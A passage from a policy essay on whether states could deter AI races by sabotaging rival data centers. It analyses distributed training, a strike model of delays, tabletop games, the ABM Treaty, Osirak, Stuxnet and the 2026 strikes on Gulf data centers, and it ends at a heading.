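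Covenant-72B did slightly better than Llama 2 70B on the knowledge test and somewhat worse on tests of common sense, after training on little more than half as much text. This is impressive for a network that anyone could join or leave, but it is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because Lidin and colleagues used different data and a different training recipe from Meta's. Consilience was trained on more text than Covenant-72B and did far worse, so the details of the method evidently matter a lot.

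Google's test is more relevant to a state that owns its data centers. Douillard writes in *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026) that the bandwidth it used is "relatively achievable" with existing connections between such facilities, so the company did not need to lay new fibre. Ordinary data parallelism over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The Google team calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a serious run would arrange for more bandwidth. In a simulation with a 5-billion-parameter model and eight data centers, Google's method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism.

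The team also compared the quality of models trained with the two methods, at sizes up to 9 billion parameters. At 9 billion, the new method averaged 68.0 on text tests and the ordinary one 67.8. On tests with images, the new method scored 55.3 and the ordinary one 56.2. In a smaller model, training with sixteen groups gave slightly worse results than training with eight. These results look better than Epoch AI's calculated penalty would suggest, perhaps because the method has improved, or because benchmark scores are too coarse to show a moderate loss of compute. Communication remains a practical problem. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a 2026 conference paper, describes DiLoCo's exchanges as still needing a lot of bandwidth and being easily disrupted by slow or failing machines.

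### How far the experiments are from the frontier

Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token. At that rate, Covenant-72B, the largest documented model trained over the internet, used about 4.8 × 10²³ calculations to train on 1.1 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's figures imply about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, a frontier model xAI released the year before, in 2025, or about a thousand times as many. Google does not state how much text it used in its 12-billion-parameter test, but at the common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, Grok 4 would have taken nearly 30,000 times as many calculations as that test. Google trained Gemini 2.5, also a frontier model, in several buildings, but they were probably close together.

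Epoch AI finds that training over the internet has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. It doubts that internet training will reach the frontier this decade, because finding enough chips is difficult. Based on the sizes of a large volunteer science project and Bitcoin, it concludes that internet training networks might grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000.

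A government would not have this obstacle, because it could buy chips or take over the ones its companies own. The forecast is therefore reassuring about volunteers but has little bearing on states. A state still lacks a demonstration that low-communication training works at a thousand times the scale. Epoch AI thinks this is probably feasible, and the Google team found that its method compared better with ordinary training as models grew, but neither has tested it on a frontier model.

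### Reinforcement learning

Developers use reinforcement learning after pretraining to make a model better at reasoning. Many copies of the model attempt a set of problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Much of the work is generating answers, and copies at different sites can do this without communicating, as long as they can send back text and occasionally receive new weights. An answer of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes, whereas the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model, at two bytes each, are 64 gigabytes.

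In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the copies of the model that generate answers can keep working while new weights are on their way, using a version that is often two to five steps old. The American company Prime Intellect used this method for INTELLECT-2, improving a 32-billion-parameter model with answers from more than 800 contributing machines. According to Epoch AI, the machines generating answers used four times as much compute as those updating the weights, so about 80% of the compute could be almost anywhere and only 20% needed fast links. But Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 at a centralized site, so the method is less well tested at scale on scattered machines.

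For the same reason, an intelligence recursion would probably be easier to disperse than a pretraining run. The AIs doing the research would spend much of their time generating text and code, though their experiments and the training of their successors could still need a large cluster.

### What dispersal does to sabotage

Training across more sites gives a rival more to disable, but how much this protects a project depends on how the sites work together. If they exchange updates after every step, the project is harder to destroy but easier to interrupt, because losing one site can stop them all until the developer reorganizes the run. For example, if each of 23 sites is available 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 23 are available together only 79% of the time.

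Decoupled training removes most of that weakness. Douillard reports that training continued after the loss of whole groups of chips. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, eight decoupled groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for an ordinary system that can drop failed parts. If a developer lost one of eight equal sites halfway through a 100-day run, the other seven would finish about a week late. In the earlier model of deterrence, an attack that leaves so much of the prize intact would not deter anyone by itself. A rival would have to disable several sites at about the same time, which would look much more like a war.

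These simulations used random hardware failures, but a saboteur would not act at random. Sites may depend on the same electricity grid or network links, and they almost certainly run the same software. Dispersal alone protects a project much better against missiles than against hackers, because covert sabotage of that software could affect every site at once, however far apart they are. Developers can build in checks. For example, the training run for Covenant-72B, which accepted work from strangers, limited the influence of any single contribution and tested whether contributions improved the model.

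Training across many sites may also make theft easier. In DiLoCo, every site holds a full copy of the model, so the developer has to guard the weights at every site. Khoja counts stealing weights as a kind of maiming attack, and a project with eight sites could be more exposed to it than a project with one.

### Dispersal is not concealment

Wildeford and Delaney list distributed computing among the advances that might let a state develop AGI in relative secrecy. Whether it would keep the work secret depends on the size of the sites. The 23 sites in Epoch AI's study would each draw at least 300 MW, and the fibre between them would run for thousands of kilometres, mostly underground beside major highways. The buildings would be visible from satellites, and building the network would be hard to hide. Epoch AI says that compute spread across many large data centers joined by dedicated fibre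 is easy to track. Its study also considers using more than 1,000 sites instead of 23 and finds little benefit, "except perhaps for concealing them".

Fast fibre is therefore enough to disperse training, but hiding it calls for low-communication methods, which would let small sites use ordinary connections. With Covenant-72B's compression, sites jointly training a trillion-parameter model would each send about 220 gigabits every 30 steps, or an average of 0.7 gigabits a second if a step took 10 seconds. With eleven sites, each would also receive about 7 gigabits a second from the other ten. Many data centers could handle this traffic without new cables.

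Splitting training across sites would produce a worse model for the same amount of compute. On Epoch AI's rough extrapolation, eleven sites would need about 1.6 times as much compute as one site to produce an equally good model, so eleven hidden sites with New Carlisle's total capacity would produce a model about as good as one from a single 650 MW site. The state would also have to obtain the chips without revealing how many it had, and keep the staff at all eleven sites from talking. A rival that found one site might learn where the others were.

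Splitting the training between hidden and visible sites may be more practical. The state could generate answers for reinforcement learning at small, hidden sites and update the model's weights at large, visible ones, where its rivals could still halt the training.

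## Simulations: a model of strikes and tabletop games

If a rival halts a training run at a visible site, the project stops only until the developer finds other chips. Reconstitution means restoring a damaged AI project with surviving or newly built compute, and the faster a state can do it, the less an attack on its data centers achieves. In 2026 a researcher whom Delaney had mentored published a model that quantifies this effect. Khoja and Abecassis, who are on opposite sides of the argument about MAIM, both gave feedback on the work.

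### How the strike model works

The strike model starts with a target, the "effective compute" a state would need to train an AI of a certain level, such as a superhuman AI researcher or a superintelligence. Effective compute combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the software. If a better algorithm can train the same AI with half the calculations, the developer's effective compute doubles without any new chips.

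For hardware, the researcher used a forecast of the world's AI compute by Romeo Dean, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The researcher took each country's share, and its division among sites, from Epoch AI's data. That data includes little about China, so China's share, about 14% of the world total, comes from other estimates. The strike model lowers this to 9% by the time of an attack because it assumes the United States will have partly cut off China's access to foreign chips through imports, smuggling and remote use.

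For software progress, the researcher used a model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In that model, more compute speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. An attack removes some of the forecast hardware, which also slows software progress. The delay is the extra time the state then needs to reach the target.

| Class of strike | What the attacker destroys | Effect on the race |
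|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Either the largest data centers or the chip supply chain | Very little delay from data centers alone. The longest delay from chip supply is nearly ten times as great, but only if the attack comes early. |
| Medium | Both at once | Not much more delay at best than from chip supply alone, but the attack still works later in the race. |
| Maximal | Both, and then 90% of new compute every month | The longest delay of the three. |

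No simulated strike in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years. For strikes over a wider range of dates, the researcher roughly estimates a delay of one to five years. Even that delay would require hitting several dozen data centers and chip production sites in total.

### Why new chips make up for destroyed ones

A country could lose 90% of its AI compute in one attack and hardly fall behind, because its compute is growing. Each year adds more than the year before, so most of the compute a project will eventually use does not exist yet, and an attack cannot destroy it.

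A much simpler calculation shows the effect. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and its total doubles every year. Software stays the same, and the project succeeds once the country has a certain amount of compute. An attacker can destroy 90% of the existing compute, permanently cut the supply of new chips by 90%, or do both. The project then succeeds later than it would have without an attack, by these amounts:

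| Compute the project needs | Date without an attack | Delay if existing compute is hit | Delay if chip supply is hit | Delay if both are hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | In 2 years | 4 months | 3.0 years | 3.3 years |
| 200 | In 1 year | 6 months | 2.5 years | 3.3 years |
| 110 | In under 2 months | 10 months | 10 months | 3.3 years |

After an attack on existing compute alone, the country has 110 units a year later instead of 200, which is a serious loss. After three years it has 710 instead of 800, so the attack makes little difference.

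An attack on chip supply has the opposite pattern. It causes a long delay for a project that still needs most of its chips and a much shorter one for a project that has nearly enough. If the project needed only the 100 units the country already has, cutting off new chips would cause no delay. An attack on both leaves the country with a tenth of the compute it would otherwise have had on every later date. Growing tenfold takes 3.3 doublings, so the delay is the same in every row.

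These numbers are illustrative, and they leave out chip factory repairs and better software, both of which would shorten the delays. But annual doubling is a reasonable assumption. Epoch AI reports that the AI chips Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 had the computing power of 2 million H100s, twice as much as in the previous quarter. Those chips have about 1.7 times the capacity of Colossus 2. Part of the increase came from a switch to more powerful chips, so quarterly doubling probably won't last.

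Timing is a problem for MAIM because strikes do the most damage with the fewest targets early on, when the attacker has little evidence that superintelligence is coming. By the time the evidence is good, the defender has already installed most of the chips it needs. An intelligence recursion, the proposal's main red line, would come near the end of this process, when an attack on chip supply has lost most of its effect.

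The delay figures also leave out the drawbacks of an early attack on chip supply. Much of the world's most advanced chip production is in Taiwan, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would already make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war. An attack would also deprive China of many of the chips it imports or smuggles.

### Concentrating the surviving chips

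A government that has lost most of its data centers could take over the rest. In the strike model, the government gives the leading company nine-tenths of the country's surviving compute and nine-tenths of everything built afterward, and the company uses all of it for AI research and development. This nearly cancels the effect of a medium strike. A minimal strike on chip supply can even become what the researcher calls "involuntary industrial policy", leaving the leading project with more compute than it would have had without an attack.

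This is possible because a leading company normally has only part of its country's compute and uses much of that part to serve customers. In the strike model, customers use 37% of the company's compute before the government intervenes. If the company has 20 of the country's 100 units, that leaves 12.6 for research. Suppose an attack then destroys 80% of the country's compute. Of the 20 units that survive, the government gives the company 18 for research, over 40% more than it had before the attack. The attacker would have to destroy about 86% of the country's compute to keep the company's research compute from rising.

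The result depends on what the government would have done without the attack. The researcher argues that the fears that might lead a rival to strike would also push the defender toward nationalizing its compute. If the government was going to do so anyway, the leading project would have had 90 units without an attack. Destroying 90% of the country's compute would leave the project with 9, and concentrating compute would not offset any of that loss. Concentration helps a country recover from an attack only if the leading project had been denied some of the country's compute beforehand.

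The surviving chips would also be of different kinds and spread across many smaller sites, so training on them would require methods that nobody has demonstrated at the frontier. The project could more easily use the chips to run AIs that do research.

### If the defender stops building

All these results assume that the defender keeps building on its original schedule while under attack. The researcher doubts that private companies would. Investors and insurers would be reluctant to pay for new data centers after an enemy had destroyed the previous ones, so the government might have to pay instead.

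This assumption makes a large difference. If the country in the example loses 90% of its existing compute and then builds only half as much new compute as it had planned, the delays in the third column of the table rise from 4, 6 and 10 months to 14, 15 and 17 months. If construction stops entirely, the project never gets the compute it needs, even though the attacker has destroyed no more.

A frightened government could probably find the money, but it would have more trouble speeding up the parts of construction that are slow even in peacetime, such as getting electrical transformers. It might also need its engineers, electricity and some of its chips for the war that had just started.

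The strike model therefore describes the hardest opponent for MAIM, a government that will keep racing whatever happens. This case is worth studying because a less determined government might not need deterring. But deterrence is supposed to work by changing a government's mind, and because the model assumes the government will keep racing, it cannot show whether losing several data centers would make it stop. Delaney thinks it more likely than not that the United States would back down.

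### If software stops improving

Better algorithms let a damaged project do more with the chips it has left. If efficiency tripled every year, a state that had lost 90% of its compute could make up the loss through software alone in about two years. The researcher concludes that an attacker cannot hold back superintelligence indefinitely as long as AI keeps speeding up AI research. *Against racing to AGI* similarly predicts that more efficient algorithms, better hardware and progress in distributed training will eventually make big data centers unnecessary for going beyond the current frontier.

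Destroying chips should slow this progress too, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. How much it slows depends on how quickly the returns to compute diminish. If the speed of research rose with the square root of compute, a project that lost 90% of its chips would still work at 32% of its former speed, and one that lost 99% would work at 10%. The maximal strike does so much more than the others because the attacker first cuts chip production by perhaps 90%, then destroys 90% of the chips that still come into use, leaving only about 1% of the planned new compute.

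An intelligence recursion might be more sensitive to lost chips than research is today. Human researchers can go on thinking after an attack on a data center, but a project with 100,000 AI researchers that lost 90% of its compute would have about 10,000 left, and fewer chips for their experiments. The AI Futures Project's model includes AI labour, but nobody has observed a recursion, so its returns to compute are a guess. If those returns diminish more slowly than the model assumes, strikes late in the race would cause longer delays than the researcher found.

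*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, offers a rough outside check on the size of the delay. It estimates that having ten times as much compute is worth about one to two years. A country that lost 90% of its compute and stayed at that level might therefore fall one to two years behind where it would have been. But the estimate comes from comparing the United States and China, and new methods spread quickly between them. A leading country that lost its data centers would have nobody ahead of it to copy, so it might fall further behind.

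The same essay puts American compute at about ten times China's, so an attack that destroyed 90% of it would bring the United States down to roughly China's level. The United States would pull ahead again before long because it also adds compute much faster, but even a year could matter a great deal in a close race. The earlier deterrence model implies that a delay longer than the leader's lead can destroy most of the prize even if the project survives.

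### Who could carry out the strikes

The gap between several dozen targets and the hundreds that Mazarr has in mind may be smaller than it looks, because a large site can have several data halls and an attacker might have to destroy each one. If 36 sites had eight computing buildings each, as Abilene is to have, there would be 288 buildings. The count of sites also assumes that companies will keep putting most of their chips into a few enormous sites. If they spread their chips out, the attacker would have more sites to hit, though losing a given share of compute would cause the same delay.

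The researcher thinks the United States would find such a strike extremely difficult and China would find it almost infeasible. China would have many more targets to destroy, and its armed forces are less able to operate far from home. If the United States retaliated in kind, China would end up further behind than it began. Fearon's theory of preventive war implies that the state falling behind has the stronger reason to attack. In the AI race that state is probably China, which is also less able to carry out a strike.

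A strike would also make some of the time it gained less useful. The researcher expects the defender to respond by dispersing its projects into hardened facilities under military or intelligence control, and by concentrating on AI abilities that could defeat the new threat. An attacker hoping to give safety researchers a few more years might instead get a few years of secret military development. The attacker would probably have only one chance to hit exposed data centers, because the next ones would be harder to find and damage.

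The researcher does not reject deterrence altogether. Physical strikes are only one of the ways a state could escalate, and the strike model covers only their effect on compute. Cyberattacks or economic sanctions might be enough to keep a state from automating its AI research. But the researcher notes that highly damaging cyberattacks tend to work only once, because each reveals a weakness that the defender can fix. Nobody has published a comparable model of measures short of physical strikes, which are the ones Hendrycks expects states to use.

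### Sabotage in tabletop games

In a tabletop game, people play the parts of governments or companies and decide how to respond as events unfold. These games can include fear, bargaining and bad judgment, which the strike model leaves out.

In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis draws on two of these exercises, Superintelligence Rising and one based on *AI 2027*. In the games, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, mostly in secret. Both projects continued more slowly, and the situation was stable. Abecassis had not seen a game in which unrestricted espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development.

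This agrees with the strike model, but it is weak evidence. Abecassis calls the sample limited. If sabotage really halted development in one game out of five, someone who watched ten games would have about an 11% chance of never seeing it happen. That calculation also assumes the games are independent, but many of them may share organisers and the same sort of players. More importantly, the organisers or their rules decide how much damage an attack does. If the organisers believe that sabotage only slows AI, that will be the result however many games are played.

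The two kinds of evidence also share some assumptions. The strike model uses a compute forecast and a software model from people who worked on *AI 2027*, and one of the games Abecassis saw was based on that scenario. Their agreement should therefore count for less than if separate groups with different views of AI progress had reached the same result.

Games are better evidence about what people choose to do, and their results are less favorable to MAIM. A successful deterrent doesn't have to be used, but in Abecassis's exercises both sides went ahead with their projects and sabotaged each other, so the threat deterred neither. The sabotage did slow them both down, which *Against racing to AGI* counts as an advantage of deterrence over racing. But a slower race in which each side regularly damages the other's computers is quite different from the restraint that Hendrycks and his co-authors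 hope for.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a similar result with a mathematical game in which the United States and China each choose between cooperation and sabotage. The game begins as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage even though their economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or preemptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. The result for repeated rounds is a little surprising, since players who expect to meet again often have more reason to cooperate. The results of any such game depend heavily on the payoffs the modeller chooses, and different payoffs could make restraint the better choice.

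Intelligence Rising is a game in which about four teams play governments, such as China and the United States, and technology companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers find that the teams generally end up in a race. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes go beyond covert sabotage and take military action to stop the leader from deploying a world-transforming AI. The developers also report that disruptions to the chip supply slow AI progress without stopping it, and make the situation less stable.

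RAND ran a series of exercises on how the US government should respond to the arrival of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they took AGI to be. Those who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. People given the same scenario can evidently disagree about whether there is a deadline. A small number of games can show that such disagreements and military responses are possible, but not how often real governments would behave this way.

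### Exposed data centers and exposed projects

A project can be much less vulnerable than the data centers it uses. After a missile strike, the developer still has its staff and any weights stored elsewhere, and more chips are on the way. To stop the project, a rival has to keep it from recovering, which may mean attacking repeatedly for years.

This makes reading (A) more demanding. Rivals need some way to disrupt the project, and it has to work more than once if the project can recover in a year. Hacking might have to keep working after the defender has fixed the weaknesses it knows about, and physical strikes might have to continue long after the first one started a war.

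It also weakens the earlier argument for reading (B), that only a physical attack may destroy enough of the prize to deter a state from racing. The strike model suggests that physical attack, like hacking, mostly causes delay. A determined state might therefore still decide to race even if data centers stayed completely exposed.

Whether data centers have to stay vulnerable depends on when rivals intend to act. In the simple example, suppose the defender's data centers cannot be destroyed, so rivals can only attack the chip supply. If the project is still two years from success, this protection reduces the longest delay rivals can cause from 3.3 years to 3.0, which hardly justifies the cost of a bunker. If the project is less than two months from success, the same protection reduces the longest delay from 3.3 years to 10 months. Reading (B) is therefore much closer to the truth for a late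 red line, such as an intelligence recursion, than for an early one. States that drew the line at chip production could tolerate buried data centers fairly easily, but they would have to be willing to act years before anyone could show that a superintelligence was coming.

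## Recorded cases: missile defence limits, attacks on nuclear programmes and the 2026 Gulf strikes

No government is publicly known to have attacked a rival's AI project to stop its progress, so the historical evidence about MAIM comes from analogies. The closest are a treaty in which two superpowers agreed to stay vulnerable, attacks on nuclear programs, and recent strikes on ordinary data centers.

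### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming missiles. Each country could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of silos for intercontinental missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors in each. Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* explains that the two areas had to be at least 1,300 km apart to keep them from growing into a nationwide defence. A protocol signed in 1974, which the Federation of American Scientists has published, reduced the allowance to one area each. The Soviet Union defended Moscow, and the United States defended silos in North Dakota, at a site it shut down in 1976.

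The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) explains the treaty's reasoning that if one country builds a missile defence, its adversary may build more missiles to overwhelm it. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and 100 perfect interceptors, so 900 of each side's missiles would get through. If one side builds 500 more interceptors, the other can build 500 more missiles, and both will have spent a lot of money without changing how many get through.

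The treaty left cities exposed but let each side protect the weapons it would retaliate with. It allowed some interceptors around silos and did not stop either country from strengthening them or putting missiles on submarines. Each side could therefore be confident of retaliating, and neither had much to gain from attacking first. An agreement not to fortify data centers would instead expose the AI project, which is what the two states are fighting over. The nuclear equivalent would have been an agreement to leave missiles where the enemy could easily destroy them, and by Schelling's reasoning that would have tempted both sides to strike first. This comparison overstates MAIM's danger a little, because a state that loses its AI project still has its nuclear weapons, but the treaty's success is not evidence that exposing the project would be safe.

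The treaty also placed no limits on burial, the kind of protection that is the proposal's main concern. A literal copy of the treaty would limit air-defence batteries around data centers but let owners build as deep underground as they liked.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is more useful as an example of how to write such an agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja leave open where ordinary protection ends and drastic hardening begins. The treaty's negotiators had a similar problem, because a country might upgrade its anti-aircraft missiles until they could stop ballistic missiles. They banned such upgrades but left ordinary air defence alone. They also allowed new early-warning radars only at a country's borders, facing outward, where they would be of little use for defending the interior. The other side could check these specific features, largely by satellite. States could probably define a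 forbidden bunker in the same way, but satellite images cannot show how well a laboratory protects itself from hackers.

Small violations mattered less under the treaty than they would under MAIM. In the example with 1,000 missiles, a country that secretly doubled its interceptors to 200 would still expect 800 missiles to arrive. MAIM only works if sabotage is very likely to succeed, so one secret underground data center could matter a great deal if it were large enough to continue the project.

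The treaty had no end date, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* notes that either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary circumstances jeopardised its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the United States withdrew on 13 June 2002. A few days later it broke ground in Alaska on a missile-defence test site that the treaty had prohibited.

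The agreed vulnerability had lasted almost thirty years, much longer than Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM would have to. It ended without a war, but this is weak evidence that a state could safely leave an agreement about data centers. Russia still had far more missiles than the planned American defence could stop, so it could still retaliate. A state whose rival began burying its AI project might think it was losing its only chance to stop that project. Construction would probably take years, which the threatened state could use to negotiate or to attack.

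### Mazarr's argument that MAIM inverts MAD

Mazarr objects more broadly to the nuclear analogy. He argues that MAD kept the peace because neither side could disarm the other with a first strike. Each had a second-strike force, weapons that could survive an attack and retaliate. MAIM requires each side to stay ready to strike first, so in his view it "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD".

Hendrycks and Khoja had answered earlier critics who compared MAIM with MAD. They denied that MAIM depends on retaliation, called the parallel a teaching device, and based their argument on the particular features of AI. They added that MAD itself worked even though reality often strained its assumptions. Mazarr partly agrees with this last point. He says both superpowers explored first-strike weapons and plans, but he thinks their leaders always understood that a large nuclear attack would be futile.

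Their account of MAIM therefore matches Mazarr's description in substance. If MAIM is a theory of preemption, its supporters cannot cite the long nuclear peace as evidence, because that peace depended on first strikes being pointless. They can still cite the ABM Treaty to show that rivals can agree to limit their defences and verify compliance.

Hendrycks and Khoja themselves make a closer comparison, likening MAIM to American preemption of Iran's nuclear efforts. Such cases are rare. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, puts the number of attacks aimed specifically at nuclear facilities at arguably three: Allied operations against a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway in 1942–43, Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and its raid on a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007. None of these programs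 belonged to a nuclear-armed state. The United States considered attacking China's program during the Cold War but never did.

### Osirak

France agreed in 1975 to sell Iraq a research reactor, after declining to sell a type better suited to making plutonium for bombs. Israel first tried to stop the project covertly, and in April 1979 its agents set off explosions at a French plant that damaged the reactor's core before delivery. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes, before it had begun operating. Israel had moved from the covert rung of MAIM's escalation ladder to the physical one in about two years, which is some evidence against Hendrycks's expectation that the lower rungs will be enough.

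Many American officials later said that the raid had kept Iraq from having a bomb by the 1991 Gulf War. Reiter argued in 2005, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, that it had caused no substantial delay. The reactor was a poor source of plutonium, and Iraq could hardly have hidden an attempt to produce it there. Making enough for one weapon would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times while French technicians worked at the site and international inspectors visited. France could then have stopped supplying fuel.

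Israel estimated that the reactor could make about 8 kg of plutonium a year, while France estimated 4 kg, Iraq 2 kg and the CIA roughly 1 kg. A bomb needs several kilograms, so Israel's estimate implied a weapon within a year or so and the CIA's implied one after several years. These governments were assessing a single French-built reactor of a known design. A government trying to judge how close a rival is to superintelligence would have much less evidence.

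After the raid, Saddam Hussein released Iraq's leading nuclear physicist from detention and put him to work on a secret weapons program. Reiter reports that the nuclear program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq learned from the Soviet KGB how to disguise and disperse its facilities and how to construct buildings it could quickly repair after an attack. It also stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that inspectors could confirm the destruction of the reactor while scientists worked on uranium enrichment elsewhere.

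The best argument for the raid, which Reiter attributes to Jeremy Tamsett, is that it forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, a harder method that had not produced a bomb by 1991. Reiter answers that inspectors would have blocked the plutonium route anyway, and that Iraq had not solved other weapon design problems by then. He also cites estimates that, without the 1991 Gulf War, enrichment would have given Iraq enough material for a first bomb between 1993 and 1995.

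Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, uses newer Iraqi sources and finds some truth on both sides. She concludes that the raid started a covert weapons program but also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route. Even so, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb a decade later. Her claim that there was no earlier weapons program conflicts with Reiter's account, in which Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979. Reiter's source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whose reliability several people dispute, including a former weapons inspector who had written an article with him.

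The evidence that the raid increased secrecy is stronger than the evidence about how much time it gained or lost. Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005) quotes the Duelfer Report, the US government's investigation of Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, which found that losing the reactor compelled Iraq to pursue a more clandestine program. Even a defender of the raid in History News Network's *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* says only that it delayed Saddam without dissuading him. Reiter adds that North Korea and Iran also learned to disperse and conceal their facilities. Iran buried some of its enrichment sites, but the United States and Israel still bombed them in 2025.

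Whether Osirak counts against MAIM depends partly on what MAIM is meant to achieve. Iraq rebuilt in secret but still had no bomb ten years later. Hendrycks and Khoja want to delay destabilizing AI projects only for "some years", so a similar result might satisfy them. However, Iraq had bought its reactor from a foreign supplier that declined to replace it. A country that relies on imported chips would be in a similar position after losing its data centers, but one that could build and equip new ones would not.

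Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief suggests that this difference matters. She hypothesizes that an attack is most likely to discourage a country that has barely begun, because rebuilding may seem too expensive. A country that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster and has more reason to continue, so an attack may even speed up its program. There are too few cases to test this properly. But the United States and China are clearly advanced in AI, and in the strike model, an attack on data centers alone also causes little delay when the country keeps building.

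The raid also made Iraq's program harder to watch. Foreign technicians had worked beside the reactor every day, but after the raid nobody outside Iraq could see the most important work. Hendrycks and Khoja want AI projects to stay both visible and vulnerable. If AI developers reacted as Iraq did, the first successful maiming attack could lead them to keep the next project hidden and protected.

### Stuxnet

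Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010, is a better guide to the covert sabotage that Hendrycks expects. Inspectors' counts suggest that Iran took about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 installed centrifuges out of service, the 11 percent that Abecassis mentions. Iran replaced them within months, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

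If a plant loses 11 percent of its output for a full year and nothing else changes, it finishes the year about 40 days behind. The real delay could have been shorter, because Iran had many spare machines, or longer, because its engineers had to find out what was wrong, but these figures are hard to reconcile with a delay of several years. The attack also did little to deter Iran. At first, Iranian engineers probably took the failures for faulty equipment, so the government had no reason to give in. Iran continued enriching after the worm became public.

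The centrifuges were in underground halls, so the case supports the proposal's claim that burial alone does not keep out hackers. It is weaker evidence of how long hackers could delay an AI project, because an enrichment plant uses the same machines for years, whereas AI developers change their software constantly and can return to a saved copy of the model. But Natanz was heavily guarded and had few outside connections, and AI laboratories are much easier to get into. A saboteur might therefore do less damage each time but have many more chances.

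### The 2026 strikes on data centers

In early 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and Gulf states that host American bases. On 1 March, drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another drone damaged an AWS data center in Bahrain by striking nearby. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) quotes AWS as reporting structural damage, lost power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting.

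AWS divides each of its regions into "availability zones", clusters of one or more data centers that can take over from one another. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that the attack disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at once, which defeated the usual backup plans. Those plans work well against accidents, but an attacker can choose to hit two zones on the same day. If each of three zones had an independent 1% chance of failing accidentally in a given month, two or more would fail in the same month only about once in 3,400 months.

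| Date in 2026 | UAE | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
| March | Two of three zones disabled | One zone impaired |
| April | 37 services still disrupted, with repairs expected to take several months | A second zone disrupted, taking the whole region offline |
| September | Data held only in one zone permanently lost, with work continuing on the other two | Data held only in this region permanently lost, with no date for restoring service |

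The figure of 37 services comes from Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). Parts of both regions were therefore still out of service more than six months after the first strikes, although *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, had called the original damage moderate. The later attacks on Bahrain make it hard to say how long repairs would have taken after a single strike.

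Many customers recovered much faster than the buildings. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, moved its website to another AWS region and restored missing data from local systems. The delivery company Talabat and the ride-hailing company Careem were also soon running again, but the app of ADCB, a large bank, remained down. AWS says most customers had left Bahrain before the region went offline in April. The customers who lost data permanently were those who had kept their only copy there.

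An AI developer that kept a copy of its weights in another country would also avoid permanent loss, but it might take much longer than an ordinary cloud customer to resume work. A delivery app needs relatively few servers, and a large cloud company usually has spare ones elsewhere, while a frontier training run needs many thousands of specialised chips, which other projects are probably using. The strikes still support the strike model's distinction between data centers and projects.

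On 11 March another strike hit a data center in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary records for Iran's army and Revolutionary Guard. According to CSIS, the strike disrupted military pay and shut down online banking, at least temporarily. On the same day, a news outlet affiliated with the Guard published a list of 29 technology facilities in four countries that Iran planned to attack. Each side or its allies had now lost data centers, but threats against others continued.

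None of these attacks was an attempt to slow AI research. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* quotes Iranian media as saying that the Bahrain strike concerned the data centers' role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. The Tehran data center held payroll records. Both sides were already at war, so the strikes cannot show whether a government would risk starting a war to stop an AI project. They also cannot show whether the threat of such an attack would deter a state from racing to develop AI.

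The 2026 Gulf strikes show that a state much weaker than the United States can put an American company's data centers out of service for months. But Iran hit data centers in countries near its borders. Hitting the largest AI sites in the American interior would be much harder, and the United States could respond with nuclear weapons.

### How companies and governments responded

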